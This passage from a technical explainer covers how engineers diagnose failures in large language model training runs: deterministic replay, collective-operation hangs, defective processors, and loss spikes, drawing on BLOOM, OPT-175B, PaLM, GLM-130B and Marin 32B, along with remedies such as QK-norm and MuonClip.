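4. Compare the fingerprints with those from the original run or from another copy given the same data, and find the earliest mismatch.

If the rerun matches the original run and the anomaly returns, the cause is something that repeats, such as the data, a setting or an ordinary programming error. A mismatch points to a processor that computes inconsistently or to code whose result depends on timing.

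An ordinary programming error produces the same wrong result on every replay, so replay alone can't locate it. Engineers need to compare the run with a reference run that does the same computation in another way, perhaps with an older version of the code or a different kernel. OpGuard, the ByteDance tool that Zhou and colleagues describe, automates this comparison.

Engineers can run a replay on part of the cluster. SDCHunter, ByteDance's system for finding defective processors, uses fewer copies of the model but keeps the layout within each copy the same. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues run a deterministic training job on single machines, save a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, and look for machines whose checkpoints differ from the rest. This method makes it easy to test many machines separately, but it can't reveal a fault that arises only when machines communicate.

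The production run has to be deterministic too. If a team turns on the deterministic settings only after a failure, it replays a slightly different computation from the one that failed. ByteDance therefore leaves them on all the time. It reports that step time changes by less than 0.01 percent and that debugging time falls to 30 percent of what it was. This would shorten the hour-and-a-half diagnosis in the earlier example to 27 minutes. Holding the run would then be worthwhile if the diagnosis prevented two later failures instead of four.

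Other measurements suggest that such a low overhead takes a lot of engineering. *DASH* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, can lose up to 37.9 percent of its throughput in the backward pass when it runs deterministically, because it must add gradients in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (2026) measured a smaller slowdown, with the backward pass taking 24 percent longer. If that pass took up a tenth of a training step, the whole step would take 2.4 percent longer, which is 240 times ByteDance's limit. ByteDance wrote some of its own deterministic kernels, which may explain the gap, but its overhead figure doesn't include the work of writing them. Low overhead does seem achievable elsewhere. With *FoldAttention*'s new kernel, a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter model took within 0.5 percent of the usual time.

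Replay is weakest against rare faults. Zheng and colleagues found defective processors that gave a wrong result in every replay and others that did so in only 0.000001 percent of them. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of replays, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replays is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A few clean replays don't rule out a fault in the machine. If a fault appears in 10 percent of replays, ten replays have a 65 percent chance of catching it. For the rarest faults, a 95 percent chance would take about 300 million replays, which is conceivable only for a short fragment of the computation.

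Measuring more closely can also make a fault disappear. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy instrumentation to two defective processors, their error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing. NaN values also appeared that had been absent from the original run. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect in software, where a tracer that forced the processors to synchronise made four of 20 bugs impossible to reproduce. Heavy instrumentation also slows the run. Computing a fingerprint after every kernel added 684 percent to the running time, while computing one only where processors exchange data added 4.3 percent. The faster check can identify the faulty processor but not the operation that went wrong.

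Some mismatches are harmless even in a careful replay. When engineers first used OpGuard on a new model or type of processor, they typically found two to ten harmless mismatches, for instance in padding that the model never reads. Each took two or three minutes to dismiss, and a filter rule kept it from being flagged again.

### What the pattern of recurrence suggests

Engineers without deterministic replay can still learn from when and where a failure recurs. In one ByteDance incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The first two had similar loss spikes and the next two ran normally. Four of the remaining six spiked, at completely different steps. The engineers reasoned that a code error would normally appear at a consistent point, so they suspected the hardware and found a defective processor.

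The same reasoning would have failed for the race that began at step 3081. Its symptoms also moved between steps and layers from one rerun to the next, yet the fault was in the code. The pattern is a good reason to choose one test over another, but it doesn't settle the cause:

| When the failure returns | What it suggests | Exceptions | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same step on every replay | The data, a setting or an ordinary code error | A processor that always fails on certain values; damage already in the checkpoint | Move the ranks to other machines; start from an earlier checkpoint |
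| At different steps on each replay | A processor that fails intermittently | A race; an unstable run whose replay isn't deterministic | Check whether the first mismatch stays with one machine or one operation |
| Only on some machines | Defective hardware | A different network layout or software version; a race that depends on those machines' timing | Swap machines between ranks and keep the software and layout fixed |
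| Only at full scale | A timing or communication error that needs many ranks | A harmless change in rounding; a defective processor that the smaller test left out | Run fewer copies with the same internal layout, and rotate through all the machines |

The exception in the first row is easy to overlook. One of the defective processors that Zheng and colleagues tested made errors only on inputs within certain ranges. A processor like that could fail on the same batch every time and look like a software bug until someone moved its rank to another machine and the failure stopped.

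Small tests can also make a hardware fault look like an effect of scale. If one processor in 10,000 is defective, a test on 64 processors chosen at random has a 0.64 percent chance of including it. The test will almost always run normally, even if the defective processor caused the original failure.

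## Hangs and crashes: finding where the machines stopped agreeing

A hang is obvious, but its source is hard to find because nearly every machine shows the same symptom. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a production study in which engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to find a faulty machine by hand.

### Why one missing rank stops the rest

Every rank in a collective operation must call it at the same point in the sequence of collectives, with the same data type and size. If one rank never makes the call, the rest of its group waits, and ranks in other groups then wait for that group.

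If g5 in the sixteen-processor layout stops in the middle of the forward pass, its partner g4 waits for the other half of the layer's result. Stages 3 and 4 of copy A wait for activations, and stage 1 waits for gradients to come back. Copy B finishes its own forward and backward passes, then waits to average its gradients with copy A's, leaving all fifteen healthy processors idle.

PyTorch has a watchdog that aborts the job when a collective operation makes no progress for a set time. In this example g4 has waited longest, so its timer would probably run out first, and the first error message would come from a healthy processor. As Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, put it, the watchdog fires where the system gets stuck, "not necessarily where it first went wrong". (NCCL is NVIDIA's library for collective operations.)

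The message is generic. A support thread from the University of Geneva's cluster, *[bamboo][gpu008] PyTorch DDP/NCCL failures on specific GPU nodes*, includes a message from a rank whose last enqueued operation was number 1 and whose last completed operation was number −1, meaning that none had finished. It lists mismatched sizes, a different order of calls, an operation that never ran, a deadlock in the Python interpreter and network errors as possible causes. The thread's title is a more useful clue because it places the failures on specific machines.

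PyTorch engineers have sorted the causes of these timeouts into four groups, which Wang summarises:

- The CPU, which schedules work for the training processors, stalls or takes a different path through the code.
- An earlier computation on a training processor never finishes.
- Ranks call the same operation with incompatible arguments.
- The network or other hardware fails.

In almost all the timeouts they observed, the ranks had got out of step. This doesn't identify the cause, since either a badly placed `if` statement or a frozen machine can put ranks out of step. ByteDance's hang during evaluation, described earlier, came from defective computing cores.

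### Working back to the earliest mismatch

Liu and colleagues, who work at Meta and have an AI agent carry out much of this work, describe a procedure that an engineer can also follow by hand:

1. Align the records. Each rank keeps its own log, so the engineer first puts every rank's last known progress on a common scale, usually the sequence number of its latest collective operation.
2. Group the ranks by where they stopped and what their CPUs were doing.
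3. Walk back to the earliest point at which the groups differ. This may be well before the operation in the error message.
4. Read the code that runs at that point and look for a condition that can be true on some ranks and false on others.
5. Add two or three probes to test the explanation. One might check that all ranks made the same decision, and another might log the type and size of the data just before each collective operation.

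A probe at the right place stops the program at the faulty decision the next time the failure occurs, instead of leaving it to time out later. If the job hangs without triggering the probe, the explanation was wrong.

The earliest mismatch also narrows down which code to read:

| Earliest difference between ranks | Where to look |
|---|---|
| They call different operations, or the same ones in a different order | Branches in the training code |
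| They call the same operation with different types or sizes | Code that prepares the data for the exchange |
| Some never make the call | Early exits, exceptions that one rank handled by itself, stalled CPUs |
| Some are merely behind | Data loading, checkpoint saving and other CPU work |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a generic example, not a recorded incident. A job times out in the backward pass, and the error message mentions an all-reduce, the operation that adds up values across ranks. The ranks fall into three groups:

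| Group | Last progress |
|---|---|
| A, most ranks | Waiting at operation 812 |
| B, a handful | Still at operation 811 |
| C, one rank | No recent collective operations; its CPU is in a different phase of the step |

The alarm came from group A, but nothing suggests that its ranks did anything wrong. The silent rank in group C could have a stalled CPU or be following a different path through the code. The example assumes that the evidence points to a different path. All ranks agree up to step $t$, but in step $t+1$ the rank in group C returns early and never reaches the gradient exchange.

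The example doesn't show why group B is behind. One plausible reason is that the ranks in group B share a smaller group with the silent rank, perhaps because they hold other parts of the same layer, and got stuck there waiting for it.

The engineer now looks for a condition that could make one rank return early. One of the possibilities that Liu and colleagues mention is a rule for skipping certain batches. Each rank sees different data, so the rule may apply on only one of them. In simplified code, the bug might look like this:

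```
if batch_is_unusable(my_batch):     # true on one rank only
    return
all_reduce(gradients)               # the others wait here
```

The repair is to make the decision jointly:

```
skip = true_on_any_rank(batch_is_unusable(my_batch))
if skip:
    return                          # now every rank returns
all_reduce(gradients)
```

The function `true_on_any_rank` is a collective operation, so every rank has to call it in every step, and every rank gets the same answer. The drawback is that one unusable batch makes all ranks skip the step. Raising the timeout instead would only have made the hang longer.

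### What Flight Recorder shows

PyTorch's Flight Recorder records each rank's collective operations, and an accompanying program, `fr_trace`, does much of the work of aligning and comparing those records after a timeout. It matches them by sequence number within each group, then lists missing ranks, operations in different states and calls that came from different places in the code. In the example, it could show which ranks never reached operation 812, but someone would still have to read the code to find out why.

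The record also covers only collective operations. The AI Engineer's *Why Your Multi-GPU Training Job Keeps Dying* points out that a rank stalled in Python before it schedules an operation leaves a gap in the record. An engineer can identify the rank by elimination but can't tell from the record what it was doing. If a machine dies, it leaves no file, and the missing file identifies the machine.

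A stack trace can fill some of these gaps. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* recommends py-spy, which collects one from a running Python process. Very often the trace ends in a collective operation, because most ranks are waiting for another rank. The traces that end elsewhere are worth reading first. Engineers have to collect traces while the job is still hanging, so a short timeout saves machine time but leaves less time to collect them.

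### A hang in BLOOM's run

In May 2022 BLOOM's training run hung during validation, the periodic test on text held back from training. It had done so before. This time, according to stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*, the team managed to run py-spy across the whole job and got all the information it needed. (stas00 is the account of Stas Bekman, one of the run's engineers.)

His colleague Daniel Hesslow found that the program was stuck in PyTorch's data loader and connected this to a known PyTorch bug. The data loader can start helper processes by copying the main process. The copy includes the state of every lock, a device that lets only one thread use something at a time, but it includes only the thread that made the copy. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the lock stays locked in the new process because no thread there will release it. PyTorch's developers had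 supposedly fixed the bug, but recent comments from other users confirmed that it was still there.

The team worked around the problem by having the main process load the validation data itself, without helper processes. Doing the same for training would have slowed the run by 5 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), so the team kept two helpers there and accepted that the race could in principle occur during training. It applied the workaround to the live run immediately and merged it into the shared code 13 days later.

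The traces and the bug report together make a good case for this explanation. The workaround is weaker evidence, because removing the helpers would also have prevented any other fault in them.

### Crashes and the machines behind them

A crash usually produces an error message from a particular rank, but the message can point to the wrong line of code. The CPU gives the GPU work and moves on without waiting for it to finish, so an error may appear several lines after the operation that caused it. Engineers can set `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` to make the CPU wait for each operation. In theory, this should slow training a lot. But after the setting helped end a hang before BLOOM's launch, BigScience used it throughout the run and saw no slowdown.

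Engineers also need to know which physical machine a rank was running on. In August 2021, BigScience was training a 13-billion-parameter model when a job crashed after many hours with an uncorrectable memory error. Nobody was watching, and the cluster's scheduler started the next job, which crashed almost immediately with a different error message, that a processor was out of memory.

The team suspected that one faulty processor had caused both crashes and that the scheduler had assigned the same machine again. The cluster's administrators confirmed that a machine was faulty. The next job happened not to use it and ran normally. The team hadn't been able to tell the scheduler which machine to avoid because the logs didn't connect errors to machine names. It changed the log settings so that each machine wrote its own file.

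An earlier crash in the same run remained unexplained. A data-loader helper process died with an error that suggested it had run out of shared memory, though each machine had 94 gigabytes of it and was using about 1 percent. The engineers checked the settings on every machine and wrote a script to watch memory use, but two more 20-hour jobs ran without trouble. They noted that if the crash returned, they could avoid shared memory by using no helper processes. The following year, they made the same change to BLOOM's validation for a different reason.

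Meta's OPT team had a routine for replacing faulty machines, but *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Hardware problems and divergence both contributed to the downtime.

### Comparing ranks that should behave alike

Wang's SCOUT, an open-source tool from August 2026, automates part of the search by comparing ranks that hold the same part of the model in different copies. These ranks, which Wang calls peers, should do the same work at the same time. If more than half of a group of peers agree, SCOUT treats the rest as suspects. In the sixteen-processor layout, g5 has only one peer, g7, so the comparison could show that they disagreed but not which one was wrong. Ranks in larger runs have more peers. For example, ByteDance's MegaScale training system had 192 copies of its model on 12,288 processors.

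ByteDance's engineers also built monitoring tools for MegaScale that record events deep in the software, because many of the hard stability problems emerged only at large scale. Wang cites a case from MegaScale in which a single faulty worker stalled the whole cluster.

To diagnose hangs, SCOUT has each rank write a record to shared memory just before it enters a collective operation. The record contains the rank's step, its position in the code and a fingerprint of the operation. A separate observer process on the CPU reads this record. If progress stops for too long, the observers compare records over their own network connection, which the hang hasn't blocked.

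If a minority of ranks has a different fingerprint, SCOUT attributes the hang to the software on those ranks, and the job can restart on the same machines once someone fixes the error. If all the fingerprints match, the ranks were all set to do the same thing, but something prevented them from finishing it. SCOUT then recommends testing the processors and the network, but it can't identify which component is faulty.

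Wang tested SCOUT on 16 processors in two machines while they trained a small three-layer model. In the tests, Wang froze a process, gave one rank mismatched arguments or delayed its input data. SCOUT passed all 120 main tests and all 30 in a smaller set. These results are good for the kinds of faults SCOUT was designed to handle, but Wang introduced every fault in software. The tests don't show how often SCOUT would raise false alarms or miss real hardware faults on thousands of processors. SCOUT can also miss some collective operations inside compiled or combined code, because PyTorch's public interfaces don't expose all of them.

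Slow machines are hard to locate for a similar reason, since the healthy ranks slow down with them. Wang cites a five-month study that found slow workers in 42.5 percent of jobs and found that they wasted 10.4 percent of the allocated processor time.

To find a slow machine, SCOUT has peers repeat a sample of the work on identical inputs and times computation separately from communication. A rank that computes slowly stands out directly. Slow communication affects everyone in a group, so SCOUT looks for overlaps. In Wang's example, ranks 4 and 5 are slow when they exchange data, and so are ranks 4 and 12. Rank 4 is the only one in both groups, so SCOUT selects its machine for replacement. Repeating one layer of a 50-layer model with three different inputs every 20 steps would add about

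$$\frac{3}{20 \times 50} = 0.3\%$$

to the running time, by Wang's estimate. In the tests, SCOUT found the slow rank in all three training setups. The artificial delay was 250 milliseconds, however, while the same work normally took less than 1.6, so a real processor that runs 10 percent slow would be a much harder test. SCOUT applies the same majority comparison to numerical results, and it located all 344 errors in one set of injected faults.

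Comparing machines with one another can't reveal a problem that affects them all equally. Engineers from SKT, Upstage, Lablup, NVIDIA Korea and VAST Data encountered one on a cluster of 63 machines, where storage became a bottleneck when about 60 machines worked together. Tests on two to four machines had shown nothing unusual. The companies had to combine their measurements to find the cause.

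## Loss spikes and divergence

The loss can also rise when every processor calculates correctly and all ranks stay synchronised. In that case, recent updates have made the model worse, and engineers have to work out whether the data, the optimiser, the number format or the model's design caused it. A defective processor or a faulty kernel can produce the same loss curve, so deterministic replay is a sensible first test.

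### OPT-175B: two warning signs

When OPT-175B's loss diverged, Zhang and colleagues also saw the loss scale fall to zero and the size of the last layer's activations rise sharply. The loss scale is the factor $S$ that keeps small FP16 gradients from rounding to zero.

A falling $S$ means that gradients keep overflowing. A collapsing loss scale starts as a symptom but soon causes problems of its own, because when $S$ is below 1, the software shrinks gradients to fit them into FP16 and loses the small ones. At $S = 1/1{,}024$, every gradient below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ rounds to zero.

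The team used both measurements to choose where to resume. They went back to a checkpoint where $S$ was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate, and looked for a restart after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. The run recovered, and stricter gradient clipping also helped early in training.

The team tried other changes during the run, with mixed results:

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
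|---|---|---|
| Reset the loss scale | Cured some divergences but not others | The collapsed scale was not the whole problem |
| Replace AdamW with plain gradient descent | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back | Little about the cause, because the model had almost stopped learning |
| Install a newer version of Megatron | Less growth in the activations, higher throughput | Something in the software affected the activations |

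Zhang and colleagues showed that three things went wrong together and that restarting from an earlier point with a lower learning rate got the run going again. They did not show which of the three came first, why the activations grew, or how much each of the two changes helped.

The team had little chance to find out more. Teague's notes in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the team's engineers, describe about ten false starts in the first month, a problem in the tensor-parallel code, and a switch to a different activation function. The team made most decisions through debate and had no formal process for systematic experiments. In her abstract for an MLSys Seminar talk, Zhang calls the experimentation "rather haphazard," explaining that the team had too little computing time to test every choice separately.

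The team also suspected the data. It left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because they seemed to cause jumps in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. According to Teague, a 66-billion-parameter sister model was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one, so size alone can't have caused the instability.

Zhang also described choosing FP16 over BF16 as an oversight. BF16 runs normally have no loss scale to watch, but an engineer today could still use the OPT team's other test and check whether the activations shrink after a restart.

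### PaLM: the same batches, a different model

When a loss spike starts at a particular batch, engineers naturally suspect the data. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) describes how Google tested this in 2022 on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked dozens of times. Google's engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, including those just before and during it. The spike did not return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike then either.

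| | Original batches | Other batches |
|---|---|---|
| Model just before the spike | Spike | No spike |
| Model at a later point | No spike | Ordinary training |

The spike apparently required a particular batch combined with a particular state of the model and optimiser. Bad batches alone should have caused trouble the second time too, and if the model had been about to fail on any data, other batches should have triggered a spike.

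Molybog and colleagues don't mention replaying from the same checkpoint without skipping any batches. This would be a useful control because a one-off hardware error would also not recur after a restart, whatever data came next. According to Teague's notes on a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led PaLM's training, Google's restarts were deterministic, so the control would have been easy to run.

Skipping batches is attractive because it takes few resources and requires no diagnosis. Molybog and colleagues at Meta used it on a 546-billion-parameter model, though the loss recovered from most spikes without it within about a dozen steps.

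### GLM-130B: one layer with abnormal gradients

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) went further and traced training collapses to the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector. The group, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, trained its 130-billion-parameter model in FP16 on 768 processors, after more than 30 preliminary trials at that scale had failed. The gradient norm usually jumped a few steps before a collapse. When the group measured the norm layer by layer, it found that early in training the embedding layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers.

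The team replaced each embedding $e$ with

$$e' = \alpha e + (1-\alpha)\,\text{stop}(e)$$

where $\text{stop}(e)$ has the same value as $e$, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The forward pass therefore gives exactly the same result as before, while the embedding layer receives only $\alpha$ times its usual gradient. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most spikes disappeared. The final run still diverged three times at a late stage, and each time the team stabilised it by shrinking the gradient further.

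Zeng and colleagues found the remedy by trial, and it is less clear why it works than where the abnormal gradients were. AdamW divides each gradient by its own recent size, so a constant factor of 0.1 mostly cancels out of the embedding layer's updates. The benefit may have come through gradient clipping, but this is only a guess. Suppose the embedding gradient has a norm of 10, the rest of the model has 0.5, and the clipping threshold is 1. Clipping then removes 90 percent of every layer's gradient in that step. If the factor of 0.1 first reduces the embedding gradient's norm to 1, clipping removes only about 11 percent.

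*Spike No More* (2023) compared several methods on smaller models and found that the one matching GLM-130B's remedy, which it calls Embed Detach, did not prevent spikes. Normalising the embeddings or scaling them up did. The paper's explanation is that normalisation layers near the input divide by the spread of the values they receive, so very small embeddings can lead to very large gradients. It derives an upper bound on these gradients that grows with the model's width.

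BLOOM's team had normalised its embeddings, but Zeng and colleagues rejected that method because it made the model worse. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Ai2's study of saved checkpoints from an open 7-billion-parameter model, also suggests that shrinking embeddings might have destabilised the run, along with unusually large values in the early layers. Ai2 did not test this with a new run.

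### How Adam can turn a tiny gradient into a large update

Molybog and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain PaLM's result. It depends on a small constant in the optimiser, $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero:

$$u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $u$ is the update per unit of learning rate, and $m$ and $v$ are the same running averages as before. Usually $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter, but in very large models the gradients of layers near the input can become smaller than $\varepsilon$.

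Take Meta's settings, $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and suppose that the gradients in one layer have settled at $10^{-10}$. Then

$$u \approx \frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-10} + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.01$$

and the layer almost stops moving. Since its parameters barely change and huge batches average out most of the noise, it gets nearly the same gradient at every step. In a healthy layer, successive gradients often point in different directions and partly cancel in $m$. Here they don't, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1 or −1 for nearly every parameter. Only $\varepsilon$ keeps the updates small.

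Meanwhile the rest of the model goes on learning. Eventually a batch arrives that calls for a change in the quiet layer, and the gradients rise to $10^{-7}$. In that step, $m$ becomes about $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ and $\sqrt{v}$ about $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$:

$$u \approx \frac{1.0 \times 10^{-8}}{2.2 \times 10^{-8} + 1.0 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 0.31$$

The update has grown about thirtyfold in one step, across the whole layer. If the next gradient is the same size, $u$ rises to 0.46. But the first large update has probably damaged the model, so the next gradient is larger, which causes another large update and more damage. The cycle ends when the gradients vary so much that they begin to cancel again. If the affected layer is a small part of the model, the loss soon returns to its old level.

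On this account, PaLM's loss spiked only when certain batches arrived while the layer was quiet. Skipping those batches prevented the spike, and by the time the engineers used them, the layer was no longer quiet, so the loss didn't spike.

The measurements fit the theory reasonably well. In the 546-billion-parameter model, four layers had gradient norms well below $10^{-8}$, and the gradients of the early layers rose one step before the loss did. Some layers of the larger models also showed the two-peaked pattern of $m/\sqrt{v}$ that the theory predicts. The 7- and 30-billion-parameter models had neither the pattern nor the spikes. But the four models also differed in depth, width and batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's role. The theory also doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down. Molybog and colleagues say that a similar run with a different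 optimiser, such as plain gradient descent, would help to test the theory. The OPT team briefly switched to plain gradient descent, but the model stopped making progress, so their run couldn't show whether the theory is right.

A running average can also cause trouble when $\varepsilon$ plays no part, because it can be out of date. If gradients jump from almost nothing to a steady high value, $v$ still reflects the earlier small gradients. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 0.45 at the first step after the jump and never rises much above 1. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's original default, it is 3.2 at the first step and 6.5 after ten. Averaging over the longer period makes the updates several times too large just when the model is changing fast.

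### Attention that becomes too certain

Another mechanism starts in the attention layers, where each token's query vector $q$ is matched with the key vectors $k$ of other tokens. The match gives a number called an attention logit:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and logits of 2 and 1, the weights are 73 and 27 percent. If the queries and keys each grow a little more than threefold, the logits become 20 and 10, and the first token gets 99.995 percent. The gradient through the softmax is then more than 4,000 times smaller, so training can hardly correct this part of the model.

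Wortsman, Liu and colleagues studied this problem in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). Other researchers had seen it in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. The known remedy was query-key normalisation (QK-norm), which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model multiplies them. For vectors of length 128, this limits the logits to about 11, apart from a learned scale factor.

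Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in small language models by training them at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At the high end, the attention logits grew and the loss diverged, as in large models. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without QK-norm, but with it even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at 0.3. The team also measured how the largest logit grew with model size, predicted that a bigger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it.

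The same method reproduced a second known problem, in the logits that the model's last layer produces for each possible next token. Adding the same number to all of these leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop them from drifting. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, they became very negative late in training and the loss diverged. The remedy, called z-loss, adds a small penalty

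$$10^{-4} \times (\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{y_i}$$

where $y_i$ are the output logits. The penalty holds their overall level near a fixed point.

The study also supports part of the Adam theory. Gradients shrank as models grew, and Wortsman and colleagues concluded that the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is too large and makes updates too small.

Testing an explanation on small models takes little compute, but it can't confirm that the explanation applies to a particular large run. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, and Molybog and colleagues warn that a spike in a small model may have a different cause and need a different fix. A high learning rate in a small model is a substitute for size, but it may not produce the same failures.

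### Marin 32B: choosing a remedy in the middle of a run

Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments as they happen, had to choose between these remedies in 2025. It was training a 32-billion-parameter model with a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent spikes to around step 70,000. Marin's own retrospective describes frequent earlier spikes, which the team had decided to tolerate.

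In an informal post, Marin recounts getting conflicting outside advice. Some people thought the model was already doomed, while others the team trusted said it was probably fine. The loss kept recovering, and the model was doing better than earlier ones had with the same amount of compute, so the team continued training and tried to make the spikes smaller.

| From step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
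| 56,400 | Clip the gradient norm at 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit updates more than two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| Before 80,000 | Skip such updates entirely | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimiser's state, including its record of recent updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
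| 80,000 | Replace AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser | Spiked a little later, and then the loss began to climb |
| 80,000 | Add QK-norm | Spikes disappeared |

The order of the team's early changes made sense given its measurements. The gradient norm was normally about 0.2, so clipping at 1.0 let through gradients five times the usual size. When tighter clipping failed, the team looked for an earlier signal and found that unusually large updates came before the jumps in the gradient norm. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues had found something similar in models that combine images and text. The team then limited those updates, but accidentally switched the limit off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made the later trouble worse.

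The "Bad Spike", as the team calls it, occurred around step 80,000. It was small, but the loss didn't return to its previous level. The next three changes in the table all started from the checkpoint at that step.

QK-norm had been an option from the beginning, but the team left it out because its 8-billion-parameter run and a trial at 70 billion were both stable without it. Here too, the larger model was not less stable. Adding QK-norm halfway through raised the loss at first because it changed the calculation inside every attention layer. The team kept the existing parameters and the optimiser's state, and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The model caught up after about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the post. Either figure is less than 0.4 percent of the 2.7 trillion tokens of training that starting over would have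 discarded.

This is better evidence than OPT's recovery, because the failed attempts serve as comparisons. When restarted from the same checkpoint, the run became unstable again with a rebuilt optimiser state and with a different optimiser, but with QK-norm it trained for another 80,000 steps without spikes. The gradual increase in the learning rate is unlikely to explain such a long period without spikes. Marin concluded that the instability lay in the attention layers. That is plausible, but Marin describes measurements of gradients and updates, not attention logits, so they don't show whether the logits grew before a spike. Marin also notes that Meta's much larger Llama 3 models seem to have trained stably without QK-norm, perhaps because of better-chosen settings.

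Near step 190,000 the training loss jumped again and stayed high, but this time the validation loss didn't change. An unstable model should get worse on both, so the team suspected the order of the training data. The team's software shuffled the data by stepping through it at a fixed interval, $p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$, where $N$ is the number of data blocks. If $a$ is small, neighbouring blocks, which may come from the same source, land in the same batch. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the jump did not recur. It had also replaced the mathematics texts in the mixture, so the rerun doesn't fully separate the effects of the two changes, and the unchanged validation loss is stronger evidence that the data order was at fault.

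### Building stability in from the start

Developers increasingly try to prevent spikes through the model's design, and QK-norm has become a popular way to do it. Moonshot AI wanted to train Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model from 2025, with the Muon optimiser, but attention logits had grown past 1,000 in a smaller test with Muon. QK-norm didn't suit Kimi K2's form of attention, which avoids computing the full keys when the model is in use, so Moonshot chose another method.

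Its solution, MuonClip, acts on the parameters. After each update, the software looks up the largest logit $s$ that each attention head (one of several parallel units in the layer) produced. If $s$ is above a limit $\tau$, which Moonshot set at 100, the software multiplies the head's query and key matrices by

$$\sqrt{\tau / s}$$

If a head's logit reaches 400, the method halves both of its matrices, so the same input now gives 100. It leaves heads below the limit unchanged. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training. The logits stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30 percent of the run and then fell by themselves.

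Some developers of open models in 2026 also report runs without a single spike, one of them over 17 trillion tokens. These runs show that spikes are avoidable at that scale. They are weaker evidence of which precaution mattered, because the models combine several and teams seldom repeat a smooth run with one precaution removed.

The *K2-Horizon* models, from 2026, still had loss spikes, with little of the warning that the gradient norm gave for GLM-130B. Engineers therefore can't rely on one early signal for every model. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) describes stability as an engineering concern of the training system and points to the money at stake. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs.

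### When a working remedy identifies the cause

A lower learning rate, tighter clipping and skipped batches help against most of the causes described here, because they reduce or avoid large updates whatever the cause. Their success is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. OPT's recovery, for example, is compatible with nearly all of the explanations.

Engineers can learn more about the cause of a failure from a narrow remedy if broader ones have failed and nothing else changed at the same time. Marin's use of QK-norm comes close to meeting these conditions. The evidence from OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2, is weaker because its developers moved the normalisation layers as well as adding QK-norm. Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, finds it hard to tell how much each change contributed to the smoother training.

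Failed remedies can also narrow the search. Resetting OPT's loss scale didn't cure every divergence, so something else must have been driving the scale down. Marin's spikes returned under Muon, which is evidence against an explanation that depends entirely on Adam but doesn't rule it out, because the team hadn't tuned Muon properly and the run still used Adam for some parameters.

Engineers can learn more by choosing a test whose result the competing explanations predict differently. They can run it on a copy of a checkpoint, and a few thousand steps may be enough:

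| Suspected cause | What to record | Test on a copy of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A batch that the model can't handle in its current state | The step at which the spike starts | Replay with and without the batches, then give them to a later checkpoint |
| FP16's limited range | The loss scale | Replay in BF16 or FP32 |
| Quiet layers under Adam | Each layer's gradient size, compared with $\varepsilon$ | Start well before the layer goes quiet, with a smaller $\varepsilon$ |
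| Growing attention logits | The largest logit in each layer | Cap the logits or add QK-norm |
| Drifting output logits | $\log Z$ | Add z-loss |
| Poorly shuffled data | Loss on validation data | Reshuffle and change nothing else |

The starting point matters in the test for quiet layers because once a layer has gone quiet, only $\varepsilon$ holds its updates down. In the numerical example, cutting $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ then would raise $u$ from 0.01 to about 1 in a single step, even without an unusual batch. An engineer who made this change to prevent a spike could therefore cause one. Making it deliberately on a copy of the run, though, would test Molybog and colleagues' theory directly, since the loss should jump if they are right.

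## Processors that compute wrong answers silently

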